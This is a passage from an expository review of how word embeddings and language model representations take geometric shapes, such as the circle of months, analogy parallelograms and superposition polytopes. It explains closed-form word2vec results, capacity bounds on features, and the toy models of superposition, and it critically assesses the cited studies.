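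Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this problem for a close approximation of word2vec. They replaced the loss with a polynomial that nearly matches it when the dot products are small. The model then has a slightly different target, the normalized co-occurrence matrix M*:

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

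For a pair that occurs three times as often as chance, M* is 1 and the PMI is 1.1. The two measures differ most for words that never occur together, where the PMI is minus infinity and M* is −2. Training minimises the squared differences between M* and the dot products of the word vectors. Linear algebra has a standard solution to this problem, which uses the *eigenvectors* of the matrix. An eigenvector of M* is a list with one number per word that comes back unchanged when we multiply it by M*, apart from a common factor, its *eigenvalue*. A model with *d* dimensions does best by keeping the *d* eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and using them as its axes:

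coordinate of word i on an axis = √eigenvalue × the entry for word i in the eigenvector

Training also finds these axes roughly one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalues.

The result assumes that words and contexts share one table, that the weighting makes every pair count equally, and that the vectors start very small. With arbitrary weights, nobody knows which solution the model reaches. Still, when the researchers trained the simplified model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, its vectors closely resembled those of word2vec.

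The dot products also determine the angles between words when words and contexts share one table, but not when they have separate tables. A language model's outputs likewise leave these angles undetermined. A follow-up paper, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), shows that training can determine the angles even with separate tables. If the two tables start as rotated copies of each other, gradual training keeps either from becoming stretched relative to the other, so the angles reflect the counts.

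### Why the months form a circle

The follow-up paper deals with words that have a position on some scale, such as the months. It assumes that how often two of these words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them on that scale. January and February should then have about the same M* as June and July. This property is called *translation symmetry*, and the names of the months in Wikipedia's text come close to having it.

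Four seasons are enough to see what follows. Suppose M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. A matrix with this property is *circulant*. This one has four eigenvectors:

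| winter | spring | summer | autumn | eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 |

We can check the second eigenvector by multiplying it by the winter row, which gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and by the spring row, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. The first eigenvector has the same value for every season, so PCA removes it by subtracting the average. The next two are a cosine and a sine that each complete one cycle per year. Scaling these two to length 1 and multiplying them by √0.9 puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in the order of the seasons. The last eigenvector adds a third coordinate, which is 0.27 for winter and summer and −0.27 for spring and autumn. This bends the circle into a saddle, a shape the months also have.

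The same thing happens with any number of evenly spaced words on a cycle. Take a wave whose value at position x is cos(kx). The two words at distance Δ on either side of x have the same M* with the word at x, so their values count equally, and their sum is

cos(k(x + Δ)) + cos(k(x − Δ)) = 2 cos(kΔ) cos(kx).

This is the original value times a number that doesn't depend on x. This is true at every distance, so multiplying the wave by the matrix gives the same wave times a constant, which means the wave is an eigenvector. The sine wave with the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the words form a circle and not an ellipse.

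But symmetry doesn't determine which wave comes first. If neighbouring seasons had an M* of 0.1 and opposite ones 0.4, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of 1.2 and the yearly waves only 0.6. The main axis would then put winter and summer together at one end and spring and autumn at the other. The circle comes first for the months because co-occurrence falls off approximately exponentially with the distance between them, which gives slower waves larger eigenvalues.

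Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on vectors built from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They fitted the exponential curve to the counts, and the shape of the predicted vectors agreed well with that of the real ones. They had to leave "May" out when computing the axes because most of its occurrences are the verb. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves.

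### Years, maps and analogies

A range of years has a first and a last element, so the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles within it. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially, one can still solve for the eigenvectors exactly. When it drops by a factor of *e* (about 2.7) over half the range, the first two waves complete about 0.65 and 1.05 cycles. The first rises across most of the range and puts the years in order. The second is high in the middle and low at both ends, which bends the line into an open loop. Further waves have higher frequencies and smaller amplitudes. These are the "ripples" other researchers had noticed in language models' representations of numbers and years. A plot of the first two axes leaves them out, so it shows a smooth curve.

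The curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the First and Second World Wars. So many articles discuss these years that how often two years co-occur no longer depends only on the time between them. The geometry reflects how unevenly people write about time rather than the regular passage of time.

Places vary along two dimensions. The paper used a model in which the co-occurrence of two American states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically because states aren't evenly spaced. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, for instance from one coast to the other, and vectors from Wikipedia show roughly the same pattern. This test is looser than the one for months, because the paper chose by eye the two parameters that set how co-occurrence falls off with distance, though it reports that the result doesn't depend much on them.

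If the axes are waves, it also becomes less surprising that linear probes can read dates and coordinates from representations. A probe adds up waves with suitable weights, and enough waves can approximate a straight line. What remains is the part that only the missing high frequencies could supply. For *r* axes and positions in *D* dimensions, Karkada and colleagues prove that some linear probe misses at most this share of the variance in the coordinates:

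ε² ≤ (6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *D* dimensions, so it is 2 for a line and π for a plane. For dates, the bound with r axes is about 1.2/(r − 1), or 12% with 11 axes and 6% with 21. For maps the error shrinks more slowly, so halving it takes about four times as many axes. The proof covers many evenly spaced words on a closed loop, but in a test on the years from 1900 to 2020, the error on the years used to fit the probe fell at about the predicted rate. The error on held-out years first peaked when there were as many axes as training examples, a familiar problem that a standard correction removes. A probe for latitude can therefore succeed even if the model hasn't built a map separate from its record of which places people mention together.

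Parallelograms such as king, queen, man and woman have a similar explanation, but with discrete attributes instead of a continuous scale. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and male, and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. For example, matching on an attribute might multiply the rate at which two words occur together by 1.5, and differing on it might multiply the rate by 0.5. "King" and "queen" match on royal and differ on male, so their rate is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times chance. The logarithm in the PMI turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute, so each attribute gets its own axis, and the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen". As this account predicts, word vectors built from Wikipedia did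 better with the logarithm than without it on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions.

Among earlier proofs, *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives a condition on co-occurrence that all word pairs in an analogy must satisfy, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the parallelogram with explicit error terms. The newer model also predicts which axes appear first as the number of dimensions grows. It is easy to combine with the theory of the months. If season and yes-or-no attributes affect co-occurrence independently, the circle and the parallelograms lie in perpendicular parts of the space.

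### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The vectors for the months can form a circle even when the model has no data on how often two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence between two months to the value expected by chance, which makes the month-by-month block of M* zero. They edited the table of statistics rather than the text, because deleting sentences would have changed other counts too. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their Gram matrix closely matched the original co-occurrences, which had been removed from the model's input.

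Other seasonal words supply the missing information. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". If many words depend on the time of year in this way, each month's position follows from its co-occurrence with all of them.

Suppose each season has 100 words, including its name, that all behave identically. The matrix then has 400 rows, and its four nonzero eigenvalues are 100 times as large as before: 190, 90, 90 and 30. If we set the 16 entries that link the four season names to zero, each eigenvalue changes by at most 1.9. The position of "winter" on an axis is a weighted sum over all 400 words, so it loses only four terms, or about 1% of its value. A model with four dimensions therefore keeps the circle almost intact. It would need more dimensions to represent that season names, unlike all other seasonal words, occur together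 only at the chance rate.

Limited capacity is part of this explanation. With as many dimensions as words, word2vec's dot products could match the edited table exactly, including the zeros. With fewer, the model has to approximate the table, and it keeps the large pattern that thousands of words share at the expense of a small exception. This fits the weak resource description very well. It does not help the strong form, according to which the geometry reflects only efficient separation, because the order of the months comes from words like "ski" and "beach". (Training autoencoders of different widths on the months is a more direct way to vary capacity.)

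A second version of the test checked the role of these helper words. The researchers kept only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, left the month-by-month entries at zero, and still recovered the circle. When they replaced the seasonal words with the numbers "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in no clear order. The distributional version of the semantic description predicts this result, and the test is close to the opening section's thought experiment of separating the months from seasonal words. Adding more helper words reduced the error, and seasonal words did so faster than random ones.

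Word analogies are robust in the same way. In an earlier experiment, they survived the removal from the text of every sentence containing a relevant pair, such as "king" and "queen". Korchinski and colleagues' explanation is that many other words carry the same attributes.

### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from cycles to any *group* of symmetries, meaning a set of rearrangements that can be combined and undone. If M* stays the same under every rearrangement in a group, the group determines which patterns can serve as axes. The text determines only how large each pattern is, and the small ones drop out when there are too few dimensions. For the 12 months, the group consists of shifts around the calendar, and the patterns are the sines and cosines described above. In a small Wikipedia sample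 of 17 million words, the predicted and actual positions of the months on the first four axes had an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the months.

Their new test case is Bach's 371 chorales, which contain about 24,000 chords, most of them among the 24 major and minor triads. Transposition shifts all chords by the same interval, and inversion mirrors their notes around a fixed pitch, which exchanges major and minor. Storan and colleagues averaged the entries of M* that should be equal under these operations, which reduced 300 independent numbers to 19. The averages still accounted for 82% of the variance in M* (R² = 0.822), and none of 2,000 random relabelings of the chords came close. The cosine between the chords' predicted and actual positions was 0.98 on the two leading axes, 0.94 on the next pair and 0.80 on the pair after that.

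The leading plane contains the circle of fifths, on which neighbouring chords have roots seven semitones apart, like C and G. Symmetry doesn't determine which wave is largest. Here the largest completes five cycles over the 12 semitones, and it isn't the slowest because chords a semitone apart seldom occur together, though they are close in pitch. Each semitone turns a chord by 150 degrees, so a fifth turns it by 1,050, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. Bach's habits of harmony determine which circle appears, while an ordinary chromatic circle would keep the 12 chords just as far apart.

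The third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked large language models which objects in the sky are close to each other, and found that the representations of 188 stars and constellations lie on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations and argue that the sphere is only part of the structure. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the axes should be *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. These come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, each group varying more finely than the last. The first three are the coordinates of a point on an ordinary sphere, so a plot of the leading axes would show only that sphere. The rest bend it through additional dimensions, as the higher waves bend the circle of months.

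Five of the seven models had the groups in approximately the expected order. In Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters), the best-matching three-dimensional subspace of the first four axes had a cosine of 0.92 with the true positions. The second group was weaker but still clear, with a cosine of 0.73. But the angle between two objects explained only about half of the variance in the Gram matrix, and the pattern was largely absent in one model, GPT-OSS-120B.

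The researchers looked for a source of this structure in 24 old astronomy books. In four of them, objects that are close in the sky tended to occur together, and word vectors from these four had a cosine of 0.55 with the true positions, compared with 0.22 by chance. The general Wikipedia sample was 130 times as large and had no such tendency, partly because star names such as "Algol" and "Peacock" have other uses. The four books show that a model could learn the layout of the sky from some writing, but they are weak evidence that training text as a whole has this symmetry, because the researchers chose them for having statistics that matched the sky. A simulation suggested that 32 to 64 times as much writing of this kind would produce a sphere as clear as Mistral's, and a large model could plausibly have been trained on that much.

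### From word embeddings to language models

The mathematical proofs apply only to word embeddings. They show what the vectors must look like if the table has the right symmetry and training follows the simplified rule. The symmetry has been observed in text, but it is only approximate. One of Karkada and colleagues' simpler assumptions is that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but for Wikipedia about half are negative. They also give a weaker assumption that allows negative eigenvalues. Their predictions match the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves, but usually not the overall scale.

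The evidence for large language models consists only of comparisons with the predicted shapes. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and found the expected circle for the months, along with a curve for the years and slowly varying patterns for the states. Some of the structure had other causes. Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar representations. The first axis for the states mostly separated two-token names, like New York, from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

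Given only the word "May", Gemma places it away from the circle of months in every layer. When the full prompt makes clear that May is a month, its representation moves toward its proper place from layer to layer. The co-occurrence theory cannot explain this process because it gives each word only one vector.

Some of the comparisons are also less independent than they look. For the sky, Storan and colleagues could not measure the co-occurrences in Mistral's training text, so they used the Gram matrix of the activations instead. They did the same with ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, where the predicted positions had a cosine of 0.91 with the actual ones. These results show that the activations have the symmetry and the axes that go with it, but not that the symmetry came from the text. The removal test used word embeddings, and nobody in that study retrained a language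 model on edited text to see whether its circle would remain.

There are still reasons to expect a connection between co-occurrence and the geometry of language models. Several studies cited by Karkada and colleagues found that language models learn correlations between pairs of tokens before more complicated ones, so later learning could build on the existing geometry. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also supports a connection, using a simplified model of next-token prediction in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. But a transformer could also represent months in a circle because this helps it do calculations on them, and the match in shape would look much the same.

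### Statistical shapes and meaning

One could conclude that the shapes are merely statistical, because the derivation never uses the fact that "June" is a month. If someone replaced the name of every month in the text with an invented word, M* would have the same entries and the vectors would form the same circle. The derivation works just as well for a table of chords, and few people would say that a C major chord has a meaning in the sense that "June" does.

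On the other hand, the table is symmetric because of how events are arranged in the world. People write about skiing in December because of the weather, and words for the same time of year appear together because the things they describe happen together. These patterns are enough to place the months in order around a circle, even after the researchers remove the most direct evidence of that order. Karkada and colleagues even say that models trained only on text develop "a form of perceptual grounding" when they represent hues as a color wheel. Whether relations between words are enough for grounding depends on what grounding requires.

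The shapes are semantic in the distributional sense almost by construction, since M* records how people use words. This also limits what the shapes can show about the world. The kinks at the world wars are features of Wikipedia, not of the calendar, and the layout of the sky is present in books for stargazers but missing from a much larger general text. A defender of the semantic description can reply that human concepts of time are also uneven, and that people learn many of them from what others write and say. The derivation of the circle is compatible with both views.

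## How many features fit in a limited number of dimensions

In the removal test, the months still formed a circle partly because 25,000 words had to share 1,000 dimensions. A language model also has to fit many features into fewer dimensions, perhaps millions into a few thousand. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the model could have no more features than dimensions. It can represent vastly more if small overlaps between directions are acceptable, and the tighter limit is then on how many features are active at the same time.

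### Nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose we count two directions as nearly orthogonal if their cosine lies between −0.1 and 0.1, an angle of about 84 to 96 degrees. Only two directions that are nearly orthogonal to each other fit in a plane, the same number as with exact orthogonality, because among any three lines through a point, two meet at 60 degrees or less and so have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit can be far larger than the number of dimensions.

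To see why, build vectors by flipping coins, so that each of the *d* coordinates is either 1/√d or −1/√d. Every vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is the average of *d* random signs, which is nearly always close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the average is further from zero than some tolerance μ:

P(|cosine| > μ) ≤ 2e^(−dμ²/2)

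A set of *m* vectors has fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this number is 1 or less, some sequence of coin flips must give a set without a bad pair. Such a set therefore exists for any *m* up to

m = e^(dμ²/4)

With the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B and a tolerance of 0.1, the exponent is 10.24, which gives about 28,000 directions. Doubling the dimensions squares this number, to about 780 million. Doubling the tolerance instead raises the original number to the fourth power. The growth is exponential because the number of pairs increases only with the square of *m*, while the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than the tolerance shrinks exponentially with *d*. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, and arrangements better than random ones can fit more.

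There is also a minimum total overlap for *m* vectors in *d* dimensions. Their squared cosines, added over all ordered pairs of different vectors, come to at least m(m − d)/d. To see this, take the Gram matrix of their cosines. Its diagonal consists of ones, so its eigenvalues add up to *m*. At most *d* of them can be nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squared entries of the matrix have the same sum, and subtracting the *m* ones on the diagonal gives the bound. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses this bound as the starting point for the theory of interference. Whitened vectors of equal length reach the minimum exactly, which explains the typical cosine of 0.015 for LLaMA-2's tokens.

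### Storing a feature and reading it

Small overlaps add up. If *k* features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and no overlap exceeds μ, they can shift the reading of another feature by up to kμ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how this limits the number of features. It splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. *Linear representation* means the model's vector is a sum of representation vectors, one for each feature, multiplied by the features' values. *Linear accessibility* means each feature also has a probe vector whose dot product with the model's vector gives the feature's value to within an error ε. One feature disturbs the reading of another if its representation vector overlaps with the other's probe vector.

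Suppose that there are *m* features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most *k* are active at once. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a model needs so that linear probes work for every possible combination. They prove that

d = O(k² log m)

dimensions are enough, and that a model needs at least

d = Ω((k² / log k) · log(m/k)).

O means "at most a constant times" and Ω means "at least a constant times", and both constants depend on ε. The lower bound holds if ε is larger than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is a weak condition when there are many features.

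The upper bound comes from the coin-flip construction with a tolerance of ε/k, so that *k* overlaps add up to no more than ε. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell whether an on/off feature is present. The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of active features than with the total number of features. For ten active features out of a million, the construction needs about 22,000 dimensions. It needs 33,000 for ten out of a billion and 88,000 for twenty out of a million.

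To prove the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the table of dot products between all probe vectors and all representation vectors. For the probes to read features accurately, the numbers on the table's diagonal must be near 1 and the rest must be small. Such a table has a high rank, but its rank can't exceed the number of dimensions. With too few dimensions, every large group of features therefore contains two that interfere with each other. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, implies that some feature has at least 2*k* others interfering with it. At least *k* of these shift its reading in the same direction, so the reading fails when they are all active.

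Far fewer dimensions are needed if the features don't have to be read linearly. *Compressed sensing*, a field of mathematics that reconstructs signals from few measurements, shows that O(k log(m/k)) dimensions are enough to recover k active features out of m exactly. Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed, rather than quadrupling it. One method, basis pursuit, finds the combination of features with the smallest sum of absolute values that would produce the observed vector. But it has to solve a new optimization problem for every input, whereas a layer of a neural network applies the same weights each time. Garg and colleagues prove that, for on/off features, adding a bias and any increasing activation function to the linear probes doesn't change the lower bound. They leave open what a decoder with two layers could do.

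These bounds cover the worst combination of features, which may never occur in text. When feature directions are random, interference from different features mostly cancels. Ten active features in 4,096 dimensions typically shift a reading by only about √(10/4096), or 0.05, although the guarantee for a million features required 22,000 dimensions. Training rewards good predictions on average, so a language model could plausibly use far more features at once than the worst-case bounds allow.

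The bounds also don't imply that different features are nearly perpendicular unless the lengths of the vectors are limited. Suppose there is one direction cᵢ for each feature and two extra directions, a* and b*, and for simplicity that all of them are exactly perpendicular unit vectors. Feature *i* has the representation vector cᵢ + 3a* and the probe vector cᵢ + 3b*. Each probe then reads its feature perfectly, with a dot product of 1 with its own feature and 0 with every other. But any two representation vectors have a cosine of 0.9, and a feature's representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. Someone who measured only cosines between representations would conclude that the features were almost identical. (The shared part, 3a*, has the same effect as the common vector that gave cats and buses a high cosine earlier.) If all the vectors have lengths near 1 and the error is small,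 a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

### The toy models of 2022

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to check whether they use this room. Others had already suspected that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which is now called superposition. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) trace the trade-off between capacity and overlap to research on memory networks in the 1980s. The toy models gave superposition its usual definition and demonstrated it clearly.

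The input *x* is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into a shorter vector *h*, then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a bias for each feature. Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature *i*, which the model uses both to store the feature and to read it. Training minimises

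L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* costs.

Without the ReLU, the model does best by giving one dimension to each of the most important features and dropping the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave a model five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

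The reason becomes clear from the loss for inputs in which a single feature is active at full strength:

L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The first sum gets smaller as the model represents more features. The second is the error from interference, and the ReLU removes the part caused by negative overlaps. Inputs with several active features add further errors, but these inputs are too rare to matter much when features are sparse.

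Shi and colleagues give the simplest example, in which two on/off features share one dimension, one pointing up and the other down. The model can read both correctly unless they are active together, when they cancel. If each is independently active in 5% of inputs, both are active in 0.25%. Reserving the dimension for one feature and always reporting the other as absent would give a wrong answer in 5% of inputs. A linear readout of the shared dimension can't explain more than half the variance of either feature, however sparse they are. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a feature that the next layer could read well with a ReLU.

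Elhage and colleagues also varied the sparsity and importance of one extra feature. The model dropped it, stored it in superposition, or gave it its own dimension, and the outcome changed abruptly. In the simplest cases, they showed that this happens because each outcome has its own loss, and the outcome with the lowest loss changes where two of these losses cross.

### Triangles, pentagons and repelling charges

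Suppose a model with no bias represents three features as vectors of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, their readings are each 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the third is −1, which becomes zero, so the reconstruction has the right features at half their strength.

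In that case, *h* still determines the features' values exactly as long as none is negative and at most two are active, so a better decoder could recover them. The features are represented linearly but the readout gives the wrong values, which is a small example of Garg and colleagues' distinction. If all three are equally active, however, their vectors add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

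The triangle is still a good choice for sparse features. If each feature is on in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004. Dropping one feature and storing the other two perfectly would give an error of about 0.05.

In a pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while features two steps apart have a dot product of −0.81. The ReLU sets negative outputs to 0, but an active feature still gives each neighbour a false output of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove this but also reduce the active feature's output to 0.69. The model can compensate by lengthening the vectors to 1.20 and using a bias of −0.45, so that a feature at full strength has an output of 1 and its neighbours have outputs of 0. But a feature at strength 0.5 then has an output of only 0.28, and one below 0.31 has an output of 0. In the trained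 pentagons, Elhage and colleagues found a slight negative bias and vector lengths adjusted to compensate for it.

They measured how much room each feature gets by its *dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the triangle it is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The dimensionalities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the trained models did not spread their features evenly over all possible values. The features clustered at fractions that belong to particular shapes:

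| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the *Thomson problem* of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel each other. The square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees, is the solution for eight electrons. The two problems are similar because the first sum in L₁ is constant for a fixed number of equally important features, all of length 1, with no bias. The loss then depends only on interference, and reducing that means spreading points over a sphere. Unlike electrons, which repel each other at any distance, two features more than 90 degrees apart add nothing to the loss.

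The toy models also combined small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. Five electrons on a sphere form a triangle around the equator with one electron at each pole. When the models used this shape, the three features in the triangle each had a dimensionality of 2/3 and the two at the poles each had 1/2, because the triangle and the pair don't interfere with each other.

The shapes distort when some features are active more often than others. Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active 5% of the time, and changed how often one of them was active. When it was active more often, the others moved away from it. When it was active less than about 40% as often as the others, the model stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

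Elhage and colleagues thought that this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and might partly be a peculiarity of their model. Later work supports this caution. Shi and colleagues report that a toy model with a quadratic objective tends to put its features in one large block, whereas the ReLU model forms small polytopes. Bounds on overlap limit which arrangements are possible, but they don't predict which one training will find. Researchers have also found single neurons that respond to several unrelated features in networks with enough dimensions to represent every feature separately. This mixing comes from random starting weights that happened to assign those features to the same neuron, not from a shortage of dimensions.

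### The spectrum of interference

The Gram matrix compares features two at a time, and its pattern is hard to see unless related features are next to each other. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the *frame operator*, F = WWᵀ, which has one row per dimension instead of one per feature and doesn't change when the features are reordered.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails form an opposite pair on the axis perpendicular to it. The frame operator is

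F = [[3/2, 0, 0], [0, 3/2, 0], [0, 0, 2]].

Its eigenvalues are 3/2 for the plane, where three features share two dimensions, and 2 for the axis, where two features share one. Their inverses, 2/3 and 1/2, are the dimensionalities from the toy models. For any weight matrix, one can calculate how much of a feature's squared length lies in each *eigenspace*, the set of directions with the same eigenvalue. Parts of features that lie in different eigenspaces can't interfere with each other. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when a toy model uses all its capacity, each feature lies entirely in one eigenspace, and they classify the shapes from the earlier work by their symmetries.

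The eigenvalues alone don't determine the groups. Two triangles in perpendicular planes give F an eigenvalue of 3/2 in all four dimensions, so F can't show which features belong to which triangle. This is one reason the classification also needs the symmetries within an eigenspace.

Their most useful distinction for the dispute about meaning is between two reasons features share dimensions. *Incidental* interference occurs when a model reuses dimensions for unrelated features that seldom occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. *Structural* interference occurs when features share a subspace because they are related, like the days of the week. The eigenvalues alone don't show which kind is present. Three unrelated features spaced 120 degrees apart have the same eigenvalues as features for rock, paper and scissors in the same arrangement. Showing that the triangle is structural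 requires evidence about the data or about how the model uses it.

### Estimates for real language models

*Representational Capacity* tries to calculate how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in actual models. It estimates the tolerance as the mean plus two standard deviations of the cosines between all token embeddings, which gives 0.0645 for LLaMA-2 7B. At that tolerance, a formula fitted to random vectors allows only 277 directions, although the model has 32,000 tokens. A second formula, fitted to vectors that were directly optimized to keep their largest overlap small, gives about 40 million directions for the same model.

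The paper's comparison doesn't support its conclusion that training packs vectors far more tightly than chance would. The formula requires every pair to stay within the tolerance, while the estimate from the embeddings allows some pairs to exceed it. The same estimate gives a tolerance of 0.031 for 32,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, because the cosines between them have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64. By this measure, the trained embeddings overlap more than random vectors do. The figure of 277 is also not an upper limit, since 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions fit in the space.

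The optimization shows that deliberate packing beats random packing. But the experiments used at most 32,000 vectors, so 40 million is an extrapolation by a factor of more than a thousand. The result is also extremely sensitive to the tolerance. At 8,192 dimensions, raising it from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimate from 240 million to 200 trillion. The most important limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that it uses embeddings as a stand-in for features without evidence that the two have the same tolerance. Its estimates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for counting the features in any one model.

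In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) connect superposition to how a model's loss falls as the model grows, which is easier to measure. They trained a version of the toy model in which some features are more frequent than others. They controlled how many features the model represented by changing a training setting that shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors.

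With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, and its loss comes from the rest. How quickly the loss falls as the number of dimensions, d, grows depends on the feature frequencies. For example, if the frequency of the *i*th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss should be proportional to 1/d^0.2, so doubling the dimensions reduces it by only 13%. With strong superposition, the model represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. A typical overlap is about 1/√d, and the error depends on its square, so the loss is proportional to 1/d. Doubling the dimensions therefore halves the loss, unless the frequencies are very uneven.

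Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The average squared cosine between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/d. They also fitted the models' losses with a term proportional to 1/d^α plus a constant for the part of language that no model can predict. The exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04, and they inferred a value of 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, which come from a well-known study of scaling. Both are close to the predicted value of 1.

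The agreement is encouraging, but it could have other causes. Random vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so finding this value in the unembedding table doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in any special way. Wider models also usually have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement must come from the additional processing. They suppose that this part falls at a similar rate, but they don't know its form. Shi and colleagues likewise accept the connection as empirical and regard the mechanism as unproven.

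### What capacity alone predicts

If all features are independent, equally frequent and equally important, we can predict from capacity that their directions will spread apart and roughly how much they must overlap. As with the reassigned vectors for cat, dog, car and bus in the opening section, we can't predict which feature gets which direction, because swapping any two features in a toy model of this kind doesn't change the loss.

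Differences in frequency and importance break the symmetry by giving some features more space than others, but they don't bring features with related meanings closer together. A shape such as a pentagon is therefore not evidence of meaning until we know which features are at its corners. The toy models could produce angles that match people's ratings, like those Kozlowski and Boutyline found, only if the features were not independent, since features that occur together may end up close to each other when dimensions are limited.

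## When limited room places related words together

The toy models of superposition predict how much room features need, but their features are mostly independent, so they cannot explain why "January" lies near "February". *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that even a complete list of a model's features, each perfectly described, would not explain its latent space, because the placement of the feature vectors has a rich structure of its own.

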